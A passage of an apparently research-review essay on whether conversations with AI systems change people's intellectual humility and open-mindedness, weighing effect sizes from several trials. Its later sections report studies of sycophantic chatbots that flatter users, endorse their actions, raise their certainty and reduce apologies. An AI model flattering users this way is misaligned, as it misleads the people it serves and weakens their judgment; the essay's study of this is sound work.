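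Openness to experience is a poor substitute for AOT. It includes curiosity about ideas, but also imagination and a taste for art, so a person can score high on it because they often visit galleries. In a 2012 study, Jackson and colleagues raised openness in older adults through 16 weeks of reasoning exercises and puzzles. That increase doesn't show that the participants also became fairer to the other side of an argument.

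In 2021, Stieger and colleagues published a randomized trial of a smartphone coaching app with 1,523 adults. People chose a trait they wanted to change and worked on it for three months. Their self-ratings moved in the direction they wanted and had not slipped back three months later. Friends and relatives also noticed a change, at least in people who wanted to increase a trait. This is some of the best evidence that a few months of practice can alter a disposition. But these people were deliberately working on a trait they had chosen, whereas someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet isn't trying to change a trait.

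### Stubborn traits or weak treatments?

These results may mean that general dispositions barely change and that most treatments affect only a person's temporary state. Or perhaps dispositions can change, but the treatments were too short and weak to change them. If the second explanation were right, we would expect longer treatments to have larger effects.

| Treatment | Length | Effect on humility or wise reasoning, in standard deviations | Last measured |
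|---|---|---|---|
| Writing about one's values | A few minutes | 0.27 | The same day |
| Third-person diary | 1 week | About 0.16 | 1 day after |
| Third-person diary | 4 weeks | About 0.10, not significant | 1 week after |
| Online course, students | 4 weeks | 0.24 | At the end |
| Online course, finance officers | 8 weeks | 0.37 (rise in the course group) | 8 weeks after, at 0.36 |

Longer interventions did not clearly produce larger changes. A few minutes of writing did about as much as four weeks of an online course, and the month-long diary did no better than the week-long one. These results, along with the unchanged self-ratings after five weeks of philosophy, fit the idea that researchers are mostly changing temporary states, which shift and revert quickly.

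The comparison is rough because the measures differ. Linguists scored the debates within minutes of the writing exercise, when any effect on behaviour should have been strongest. The online course had to change how people described themselves in general, weeks after some of the lessons. The course's effect of 0.24 may therefore be a bigger achievement than the writing exercise's 0.27.

The finance officers' general humility was still higher after two months, which is evidence against the idea that only temporary states change. Their trial had enough problems that I wouldn't rely on it much, but the personality studies are harder to dismiss. If therapy and coaching can change personality for months, it would be odd if open-mindedness couldn't change too.

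This is easier to explain if the treatments were too weak. Nine diary entries are little practice compared with twenty years of arguing in the usual way. Weak treatments don't explain as well why the month-long diary did no better than the shorter one, or why the waiting-list group showed no gain from a course that had apparently worked for the others. Both results are imprecise enough that they could be due to chance.

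There is fairly good evidence that treatments change humility as a temporary state, but little that they change it as a disposition, partly because so few researchers did follow-up tests. Musholt and colleagues report that gains in adults lasted anywhere from a few minutes to over a month, and according to the encyclopedia entry, replications are needed before researchers can say confidently how to increase humility. There is even less evidence for AOT, since none of the humility experiments above used it as an outcome.

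An average gain may also hide harm to some people. Musholt and colleagues point out that a treatment that increases self-doubt could help the overconfident majority but harm underconfident people. Both groups would appear to improve on a humility scale.

Ordinary use of an assistant would probably change these traits less than treatments designed to raise humility, which have mostly managed 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. The effect of Mahjabin and Baten's AI dialogue falls within that range. A study that could detect only an effect of 0.5 would therefore be likely to miss the effect of ordinary use. The diarists were practising a particular way of thinking, while most conversations with an assistant will be about recipes, code and emails. However, a person who talks with an assistant every day for six months has about 180 conversations, twenty times as many sessions as the average diarist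 had. If repetition alone can change dispositions, that could matter more than anything psychologists have tried.

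## Can AI conversations designed for the purpose make people more open-minded?

The diaries and the online course took weeks, and participants mostly worked through them alone. An AI system can question hundreds of people at once, each about their own answers. Researchers have used AI systems to teach humility directly, to argue with people politely, and to have people practise arguing for the other side.

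### A 12-minute lesson in humility

Mahjabin and Baten recruited 400 US adults online and randomly assigned half of them to talk with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility. They instructed the model to cover three parts of humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and being willing to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. Each of its messages had to respond to what the participant had just written and ask one open question, in about 20 to 40 words.

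The conversation had three four-minute stages based on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to move pupils from remembering an idea to using it. Participants first explained intellectual humility in their own words, then applied it to scenarios, and finally came up with their own examples, such as a situation in which a lack of humility causes problems. The other 200 people spent the same time talking with the model about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

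Everyone filled in Leary's six-item scale, rating each statement from 1 to 7, before the conversation, straight after it and 14 days later.

| | Change straight after | Change after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Humility dialogue | +0.26 | +0.14 |
| Unrelated chat | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Difference | 0.187 | 0.187 |

Mahjabin and Baten conclude that the effect lasted two weeks without detectable decay. This is true of the gap between the groups, but the treated group's own gain nearly halved. Scores in both groups fell by about 0.12 points after the day of the experiment, perhaps because any pleasant chat briefly leads people to describe themselves a little more generously. The gap is still the right figure, since the control group shows what would have happened without the lesson. But the margin of error is wide enough that up to half the gap could have faded. Dropout is unlikely to explain the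 result, because 174 people in the treated group and 172 in the control group completed all three questionnaires.

The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats, Republicans and independents. But the treated group included only 43 Republicans, so the trial could have missed a difference between the parties as large as the effect itself.

### Counting the people who changed

An average gain of 0.19 points could come from everybody changing slightly or from a few people changing a lot. To count the people who changed, Mahjabin and Baten used the reliable change index, which divides the change in a person's score by the change that measurement error alone would typically produce. Before the conversation, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.763 and an alpha of 0.864, which give the threshold in three steps:

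- The typical error in one score is 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) = 0.281.
- The typical error in the difference between two scores is 0.281 × √2 = 0.398.
- Error alone should exceed 1.96 times that amount, or 0.78 points, in only 5 percent of people, half of them rising and half falling.

Someone who goes from 5.0 to 6.0 has an index of 1.0 / 0.398, or 2.5, and counts as reliably improved, but someone who goes from 5.5 to 6.0 has an index of 1.3 and does not count. Because the score is an average of six whole numbers, their total must rise by at least five points to reach the threshold.

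In the treated group, 14.5 percent of people improved reliably and 1 percent declined. In the control group, 4.5 percent improved and 2.5 percent declined. Subtracting declines from improvements gives 13.5 percent for the treated group and 2 percent for the control group, a difference of 11.5 percentage points, or about one person in nine.

In *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that the index flags too many unchanged people as changed when researchers calculate it from alpha, which usually overstates how steady scores are over time. Here, 7 percent of the control group changed "reliably" in one direction or the other, close to the 5 percent expected by chance, so the threshold seems about right.

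The tripled rate of improvement, which Mahjabin and Baten present as further support for their result, adds less than it seems to. Estrada, Ferrer and Pardo (2019), in *Statistics for Evaluating Pre-post Change*, simulated hundreds of thousands of samples and found that the share of reliable changers closely follows the average change. When the average rises, more people cross any fixed threshold. But their simulations gave both groups' changes the same spread, whereas in Mahjabin and Baten's study the standard deviation of the changes was 0.45 in the treated group and 0.34 in the control group. If the changes followed a bell curve, the higher average alone would have put about 6 percent of the treated group over the threshold, and the wider spread would have raised that to about 12 percent. So some people responded to the lesson much more than others.

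The scale's upper limit probably hid some improvement. The average participant started at 5.9 out of 7, where 6 means "agree". If scores followed a bell curve, roughly a third of participants would have started too high to gain five points.

### Is the effect 0.46 or 0.25?

The standardized effect is 0.46 relative to the spread of changes in people's scores, but only about 0.25 relative to the spread of their scores before the conversation. The figures differ so much because the control group's scores hardly changed in the few minutes between questionnaires.

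If scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the standard deviation of the changes is the standard deviation of the scores times √(2(1 − r)), where r is the test-retest correlation. The control group's correlation was 0.90, which gives 0.763 × √0.2 = 0.34, the value the researchers observed. If they had waited a year for the second questionnaire and the correlation had fallen to 0.6, the standard deviation of the changes would have been 0.68. The same gain of 0.187 points would then have given an effect size of 0.27, about 40 percent smaller.

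For this reason, meta-analysts often divide by the standard deviation measured before treatment. *Group Psychosocial Interventions Following Acquired Brain Injury* does so because the treatment can't have influenced it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* uses the same formula for studies that test students before and after.

The 0.46 correctly describes how clearly the gain stands out from people's ordinary fluctuations, which is useful for deciding how many participants a study needs. But readers usually want to know how far the treatment moves someone relative to other people. An effect of 0.25 takes an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, while 0.46 would take them to the 68th.

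An increase of 0.187 points in the average of six statements is 1.1 points in total, about what the typical participant could gain by changing one answer from "agree" to "strongly agree". By either calculation, the 12-minute dialogue still did at least as much as the four-week online course did for college students. Either the dialogue is unusually effective, or it raised scores in an unusually easy way.

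### Did people change, or only their answers?

The questionnaire items closely match the three things participants were taught in the dialogue. Participants discussed the limits of their knowledge, then rated themselves on accepting that their beliefs may be wrong. They discussed openness to opposing views, then rated themselves on seeing value in opinions that differ from their own. They discussed revising beliefs, then rated themselves on reconsidering their opinions when they get new evidence. Participants who talked about cats and dogs instead had no such preparation.

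A participant could therefore have raised her score without becoming humbler. She might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly (a demand effect). She might have come to admire humility and wanted to see it in herself. Or thinking up examples might have reminded her of times when she had changed her mind, making her second set of answers more accurate than her first.

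The gap was still there after two weeks, which makes politeness towards the researchers a less likely explanation, but two weeks isn't long enough for people to forget what the study was about. The wider spread of changes could also reflect differences in how eager people are to please, though Mahjabin and Baten attribute it to differences in how deeply people took up the reflective thinking.

Mahjabin and Baten defend using self-report by arguing that no behavioural test of general humility is good enough yet, because such tests also pick up other traits. They also point out that the statements ask about humility indirectly, and that high scorers differ from low scorers in behaviour such as seeking information and evaluating arguments.

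They are right about the tests, but the link between scores and behaviour comes from people who hadn't been coached. Children who score higher on a vocabulary test usually read better, but a child who spends 12 minutes learning the tested words won't read any better afterwards. Mahjabin and Baten accept part of this point. They describe their finding as a change in humility as measured by questionnaires, and they call for a set of behavioural tests to accompany the questionnaires.

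A better control group could discuss another virtue, such as patience, after which its members would rate their own patience and humility. If their patience ratings rose as much as the humility ratings did in the original group, the researchers would have learned mainly that people claim whatever virtue they have just discussed. A third group could read a definition of humility without any dialogue, which would show whether the questioning added anything.

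The most informative addition would be a task that the dialogue never mentioned. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used such a task with 1,173 Americans, who first prepared to discuss a disputed policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The participants then discussed the policy online in groups of three, and a language model scored their messages for things like justifying claims and respecting counterarguments.

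Groups that prepared with the chatbot had better discussions than groups that watched the video (d = 0.31) or wrote on their own (d = 0.27). The same language model led the reflections and scored the messages, which might have biased the scores in favour of the chatbot groups. But participants wrote the messages themselves, and the researchers checked the scores against human ratings and another model.

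The self-ratings did not match the quality of the discussions. Writing alone lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the policy by 0.20 standard deviations, which looks like a gain in humility, but their discussions were no better than those of people who had watched the video. The chatbot improved discussions without lowering those ratings. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have picked the wrong treatment. The experiment can't show whether people became more open-minded in a lasting or general way, because they discussed the policy they had just been thinking about. To test that, researchers could use Li and colleagues' method to score discussions held two weeks after a dialogue like Mahjabin and Baten's, on a topic nobody had prepared.

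### A chatbot that disagrees and listens

People might also become humbler by talking with someone who disagrees with them considerately, without any lesson on humility. Earlier studies found this with human listeners. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, tested it with chatbots in two experiments with 1,035 Americans.

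Participants rated their views on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and US involvement in the war in Ukraine. They wrote a few sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme, and a GPT-4o-mini chatbot argued against that view. One version of the chatbot was blunt. Another hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and showed that it was listening, for instance by asking questions. The first experiment also included a version that was considerate but without the listening behaviours. A control group talked with a chatbot about firefighters.

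Hruschka and Appel measured humility about the chosen issue only, using four statements adapted from Hoyle's topic-specific scale. One was about being open to new information that might change the participant's view. Across both experiments, the listening chatbot raised humility by 0.26 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). The comparison is presumably with the blunt chatbot, since they describe the effect in the abstract as one of high compared with low receptiveness, but they don't specify this where they give the figure.

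Only the second experiment measured humility before and after the chat. Its published coefficients imply that scores on the 7-point scale rose by about 0.34 points with the listening chatbot, 0.17 with the firefighter chatbot and 0.09 with the blunt one. The listening chatbot's advantage over the blunt one was therefore about 0.25 points. That is 0.35 standard deviations of the changes in score but only 0.15 standard deviations of the scores before the chat, so the choice of standard deviation matters even more here than in Mahjabin and Baten's trial. Some of the advantage may come from the blunt chatbot making people less humble than they would otherwise have been.

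No chatbot had taught these participants what humility is, so they had less reason to suspect that the researchers wanted humble answers. That makes the result harder to dismiss as a demand effect than Mahjabin and Baten's. But participants answered right after the conversation, about the issue they had just discussed. Someone who has just heard several decent arguments against his view of gun laws can truthfully say that new information might change it, without having become more open-minded about anything else.

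In these experiments, the listening chatbot moderated people's views about as much as the one that bluntly contradicted them. Compared with the firefighter chat, views became less extreme by 0.27 standard deviations with the listening chatbot and 0.28 with the blunt one. However, people rated themselves as humbler when the chatbot listened.

Hruschka and Appel also looked for a change in behaviour. During the chat, people who talked with the listening chatbot used more considerate language than people who talked with the blunt one (d = 0.61). In the second experiment, participants then replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, and the difference disappeared. They had apparently matched the chatbot's manner without forming a habit. Those who had talked with the listening chatbot did say they were more willing to talk in future with a person who disagreed with them (d = 0.29),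 but nobody checked whether they did.

### Arguing against oneself

The students in Perkins's experiment looked for arguments against their own view only when pressed. An AI system could give people regular practice at this by asking them to play devil's advocate. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared playing devil's advocate with defending one's own beliefs, which comes more naturally.

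In their experiment, 469 Americans argued with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting or oil drilling. In half of the conditions, participants argued for their own view while the chatbot opposed it. In the rest, they argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. In both setups, some chatbots tried to win a debate and others looked for common ground. Another 58 people wrote essays for or against their own view without a chatbot. Participants who passed the quality checks could return after 14 days to do the same kind of task on a new issue, and 350 of the 527 did.

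Zhu and colleagues told participants that they were helping to collect data for training AI, and revealed the real purpose only at the end. Their main outcome was how much more favourably people judged those on their own side than those on the other. They also measured empathy, in the sense of taking another person's point of view, but not intellectual humility or actively open-minded thinking.

The researchers had expected devil's advocacy to work better, as it had in classrooms. But immediately after the conversations, people who defended their own view had become less hostile to the other side than people who argued against it (d = 0.21), and their opinions had moved further towards the other side (d = 0.20). This is probably because they had to read the chatbot's best arguments against their view, while the devil's advocates read an articulate defence of what they already believed. Immediately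 afterwards, the devil's advocates also reported taking the other side's perspective about half a standard deviation less than people who had made the same case in an essay. This effect was smaller when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win.

In the two weeks between the sessions, however, the devil's advocates' ratings of how much they generally try to see things from other people's point of view rose by an average of 0.17 of the standard deviation of individual changes. The people who had defended their own view had gained on this measure during the first session but gained no more afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people come up with themselves keep influencing them after they have forgotten the chatbot's replies, a pattern known as a sleeper effect.

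That result would matter to anyone hoping to change a disposition, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis, and they ran many others without adjusting for the number of tests. Only ten essay writers were available for comparison over the two weeks. Neither group of AI users ended the second session with significantly more of this kind of empathy than it had at the start of the first. A third of the participants had dropped out by then, and women and Republicans were more likely to leave. On the other hand, 17 percent of the devil's advocates never argued against their own view, so the exercise may do more for people who take it seriously.

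### Comparing the three trials

| Trial | What participants did | What the researchers measured | Main effect | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjabin and Baten | Discussed humility for 12 minutes | Humility in general | 0.25 (0.46 by the spread of changes) | 14 days later |
| Hruschka and Appel | Sent at least six messages to a chatbot that disagreed | Humility about one issue | 0.26 | Straight after |
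| Zhu and colleagues | Argued for about 16 minutes, in up to two sessions | Hostility to the other side, and empathy | 0.21 in favour of defending one's own view | End of a second session, 14 days later |

The similar effect sizes are mostly a coincidence, because the studies measured different outcomes with different standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways of using a chatbot, whereas Mahjabin and Baten compared a treatment with an irrelevant chat.

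The two trials that lasted two weeks also had conflicting results on whether effects persist. In Mahjabin and Baten's trial, the gap in humility was as large at 14 days as on the first day. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the drop in hostility among people who had defended their own view was gone by the start of the second session, although the questions by then concerned a new issue. Participants' intolerance of political opponents also fell in the first session, then returned to its original level.

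General humility may last longer than feelings about opponents. But the effect on humility may also have lasted because participants knew what the study was about and had practised the ideas in the questionnaire, whereas the effects that faded came from people who didn't know the purpose. Repeating Mahjabin and Baten's dialogue under a cover story, with someone else sending the follow-up questionnaire as part of an apparently unrelated survey, would help to separate the two explanations.

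None of the three trials measured AOT or tested whether people became better at telling strong evidence from weak. The best-supported claim so far is that a few minutes with a chatbot built for the purpose can make people describe themselves as slightly humbler, and in one trial they still did so two weeks later. A broader claim would require testing how people handle evidence some weeks after such a conversation. More trials may follow, as the John Templeton Foundation describes a project, also supported by Duke University, that proposes a series of randomized trials on how AI agents in online discussions affect open-mindedness.

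## What do agreeable, neutral and persuasive assistants do to their users' openness?

People ask AI assistants for advice, complain about a sister or check whether something is true, and the assistant often takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did. Some chatbots instead argue with their users, for instance to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Both kinds of conversation might change how users think in general, even though neither users nor designers usually intend that.

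### One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned a second group's, and had no special instructions for a third group. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the chat, participants rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were.

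*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain of them, presumably compared with the control group. The disagreeable chatbot left attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group.

The disagreeable chatbots' effect on certainty is less clear. Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract that certainty fell, but not whether it fell further than in the control group or only further than with the sycophantic chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) summarise the same experiments more cautiously in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, saying that chatbots told to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

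These changes are small. Someone who was 70 percent certain would end up about 74 percent certain. The chatbot without special instructions, which is closest to what people use at home, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

The third experiment separated flattery from information. Some chatbots agreed or disagreed while presenting facts, and others did so without any. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one only when the chatbots presented facts. Flattery made the conversation more enjoyable, but a one-sided choice of facts changed people's attitudes. Someone who hears five good points for her own side and none for the other has some reason to hold her view more strongly, though she may be making a mistake if she doesn't ask what the chatbot left out.

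Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects on personal conflicts. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who got an endorsement felt more in the right than the others did, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who got an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

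### Compared with what?

The gap of 1.04 points doesn't show how much the sycophantic chatbot changed anyone, because the other chatbot disapproved of what the participants had done. The published figures imply averages of about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. If people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 5, the sycophantic chatbot raised the average by only about 0.2, while the disapproving one lowered it by about 0.8. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral group because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

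In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment where 1,099 people discussed conflicts. For the neutral chatbot, one model wrote each reply with no instructions about taking sides, and a second pass removed any remaining validation. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right. But together the results suggest that much of the gap in those experiments came from the disapproving chatbot.

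An experiment by Batista and Griffiths shows how a chatbot can keep people wrong even when they are not closed-minded. They had 557 people play the number game described earlier, in which the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 showed the player another set of numbers, which it chose differently for each group.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
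|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The players who saw random numbers lost 57 points of confidence in two rounds, so they were willing to doubt an idea when the evidence went against it. The other players presumably would have been too, but the chatbot rarely gave them a reason to doubt theirs. A questionnaire on open-mindedness might therefore have correctly found no difference between the groups.

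Contradicting people also worked only half as well as ignoring their guesses. If someone thinks the numbers rise by two, the sequence 2-8-14 refutes the guess but still suggests that the numbers must rise. A chatbot that always disagrees still chooses its evidence based on what the user believes.

Dropout was highest in the random group, where 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of the group whose numbers fitted their guesses. Even if all of those people had failed, about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule. A bigger limitation is that people have little attachment to a rule about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the same thing happens with political beliefs, where people have stronger views but models may also be more likely to avoid giving offense.

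### An ordinary chatbot against no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without first talking to a chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of a sum to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk with a chatbot or not before making their final choice.

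The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Suppose that without a chat, people inclined to share give away $5 on average and people inclined to keep the money give $1, with a standard deviation of $2.50. The chat would narrow that $4 gap by about 55 cents. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen.

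Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but it still didn't push people significantly further apart than no chat did. One explanation is that people know roughly how much assistants flatter them and discount it, so only unusual amounts mislead them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less.

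People who move away from their initial leaning aren't necessarily open-minded, since gullible people would move too. But on the questions with correct answers, the chat made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. People also moved further when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and stated more facts, so they seem to have been using the information more than giving in.

The same participants became more confident that they had made the best decision. Growing certainty looked like a bad sign in the gun-control experiment, but here it accompanied better answers. Certainty is therefore a poor measure of open-mindedness unless researchers can also check whether people are right.

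### Three weeks of agreement

Each of these results comes from a single sitting. The fourth study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest test so far of a lasting change in openness. They recruited a sample of US adults that matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks.

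The researchers chose topics where a chatbot's agreement could do harm. Participants discussed things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations.

Participants rated intellectual humility, one of the main outcomes, before and after the three weeks. The sycophantic and neutral chatbot groups did not differ (d = 0.01, p = 0.861). This d is the difference divided by the spread of scores within each group, so it is comparable to the 0.25 from Mahjabin and Baten's dialogue that taught humility, rather than to their 0.46.

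A result so close to zero could come from a precise study or from a very noisy one. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the trial could have missed:

- A p-value of 0.861 means that the effect was about 0.175 standard errors from zero.
- If d was exactly 0.01, the standard error was 0.01 / 0.175, or about 0.057.
- The 95 percent confidence interval is then 0.01 plus or minus 0.11, which runs from −0.10 to 0.12.

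Because 0.01 is rounded, the standard error could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.09. The number of participants gives a second estimate. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 340 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.077. The researchers adjusted for people's starting humility, which reduces this to about 0.055, well within the first range, if scores before and after correlate at 0.7, as is typical for humility scales.

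Given the trial's results, a difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. A loss of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 44th. So any loss of humility from three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, was probably smaller than the gain from 12 minutes of instruction in Mahjabin and Baten's trial.

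The trial could easily have missed a smaller loss, such as 0.05, which would hardly matter by itself. But if people lost that much every three weeks, they would lose more than 0.4 in six months. We don't know whether such losses would add up. Participants rated several things after each conversation, and only their feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks. Their certainty stayed level or declined slightly.

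The chatbots were strong enough to change participants in other ways. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20). They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

The article's main text reports the humility result only for the sycophantic group against the neutral one. It doesn't compare either group with the people who used no chatbot or those whose chatbot challenged them. The sycophantic and neutral groups would still have been equal if all three chatbots had lowered humility by 0.3. And if being challenged raises humility, users of a neutral assistant might be missing that benefit even though the assistant does them no harm.

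### How both results can be true

Although a single conversation can make people surer that they are right, their humility didn't change over twelve conversations. The choice of comparison group partly explains this difference. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. We would expect this if the disapproving replies caused most of the gap in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But the comparison group can't explain the whole difference, because the sycophantic chatbot in the gun-control experiment apparently raised certainty compared with a chat about pets.

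The questions were also different. Suppose Carla is thinking of skipping her cousin's wedding, and a chatbot makes her surer by telling her that she is right to put herself first. At the end of the month, a survey asks how willing she is in general to admit that she might be wrong, and the wedding is only one of many things she could think of. If she has a hundred opinions in mind, and the chatbot has made her half a standard deviation less humble about 12 of them, her average falls by only 0.06 standard deviations, which the trial could not have detected.

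Timing may also have mattered. Participants in the one-conversation experiments gave their ratings within minutes, while a survey at the end of three weeks mostly does not capture the state people were in just after each chat.

Flattery may also have distorted the humility ratings. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Humility is also desirable, so a flattered user might rate himself as humbler while becoming less so, and the two changes could cancel out in the ratings. But in the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot hardly rated themselves any more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did (d = 0.06, not significant), so flattery could have hidden only a small loss of humility.

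The simplest explanation is that an assistant's agreement changes what people think about the issue they discussed, but not their general habits. Nothing in the trial contradicts this, though only a measure of behaviour could rule out Victor's problem.

People's choice of assistant may be a better sign of openness than their ratings. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three unlabeled chatbots, 55 percent chose to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Choosing whom to listen to is a little like choosing which articles to read, and researchers could track how that choice changes over months. But people don't want unlimited flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, participants found the more sycophantic version less useful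 and less enjoyable.

### Persuading people with evidence

A chatbot that argues back usually changes minds more than one that agrees. For example, in the 2026 study *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, an opposing chatbot shifted people's opinions more than two other kinds did, although people trusted it less. The largest effects come from chatbots that dispute conspiracy theories.

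Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A chatbot then answered their reasons with counterevidence. In the second of two experiments, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 1.4 points in the control group, who talked with a chatbot about an unrelated topic. Of the treated people who started above the midpoint, 23 percent ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group.

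The groups differed by 0.88 standard deviations of the starting ratings. The effect looks somewhat larger than it would in the general public because the researchers included only people who rated their theory at 50 or more, and those people's starting ratings vary less. But a fall 13 points larger than the control group's is still a lot for one conversation.

People mostly responded to the evidence. In the first experiment, the usual chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points, while one that tried to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument reduced it by only 3.8. Part of that smaller drop might have happened anyway, as a small drop in the other experiment's control group suggests. Like the test that separates Maria from Tom, this compares how far people move for good reasons and for poor ones, and the participants as a group looked more like Maria. Telling people in advance that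 the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed it if the warning had cut the chatbot's effect by about half.

To find out whether such people also become more open-minded, Costello and colleagues reanalyzed data from an experiment they had published in 2024. About 12 days after the conversations, participants had filled in the six-item AOT subscale by Newton et al. The analysis covered 365 people who had discussed their conspiracy theory and 258 who had discussed something else. The two groups' scores were almost the same (d = 0.04, 95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.20).

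The researchers measured AOT only after the conversations, but they assigned participants to conversations at random, so the groups should have started out about equal. Nearly the same share of each group completed the follow-up (78.0 and 78.7 percent). The lack of a baseline measurement mainly made the estimate less precise. If baseline scores had been available and had correlated at 0.7 with the later ones, the interval would have run from roughly −0.07 to 0.15.

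As it stands, the result makes it unlikely that self-reported openness rose by more than 0.2 standard deviations or fell by more than 0.12. The 2024 conversations had reduced conspiracy belief by about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations, so even a large, well-founded change of mind seems to have had little effect on how people said they treat evidence.

That may be because people who believe a conspiracy theory often think they followed the evidence in the first place. Someone who stops believing the moon landings were faked has learned something about the moon landings, but he may have agreed all along that people should listen to evidence, and he still does.

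People with higher AOT scores changed their minds more. The conversation reduced conspiracy belief by a further 3.7 points for each additional standard deviation of AOT, though it also worked well on people with low scores (12.2 points at one standard deviation below the mean). Participants filled in the scale afterwards, so those who had changed their minds might have concluded that they were open-minded. If so, the treated group should have scored higher on average, and it didn't. The link is still uncertain, because a conventional test found it significant (p = 0.009) but the researchers' Bayesian analysis barely favoured a link over none.

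### Judging the news without help

People who let an assistant check their facts might also get worse at checking facts themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same four with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new ones alone.

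People's accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than before the discussion. But on new items that they judged alone at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones. People didn't get more of the real items right, as they should have if they had simply become readier to call everything real.

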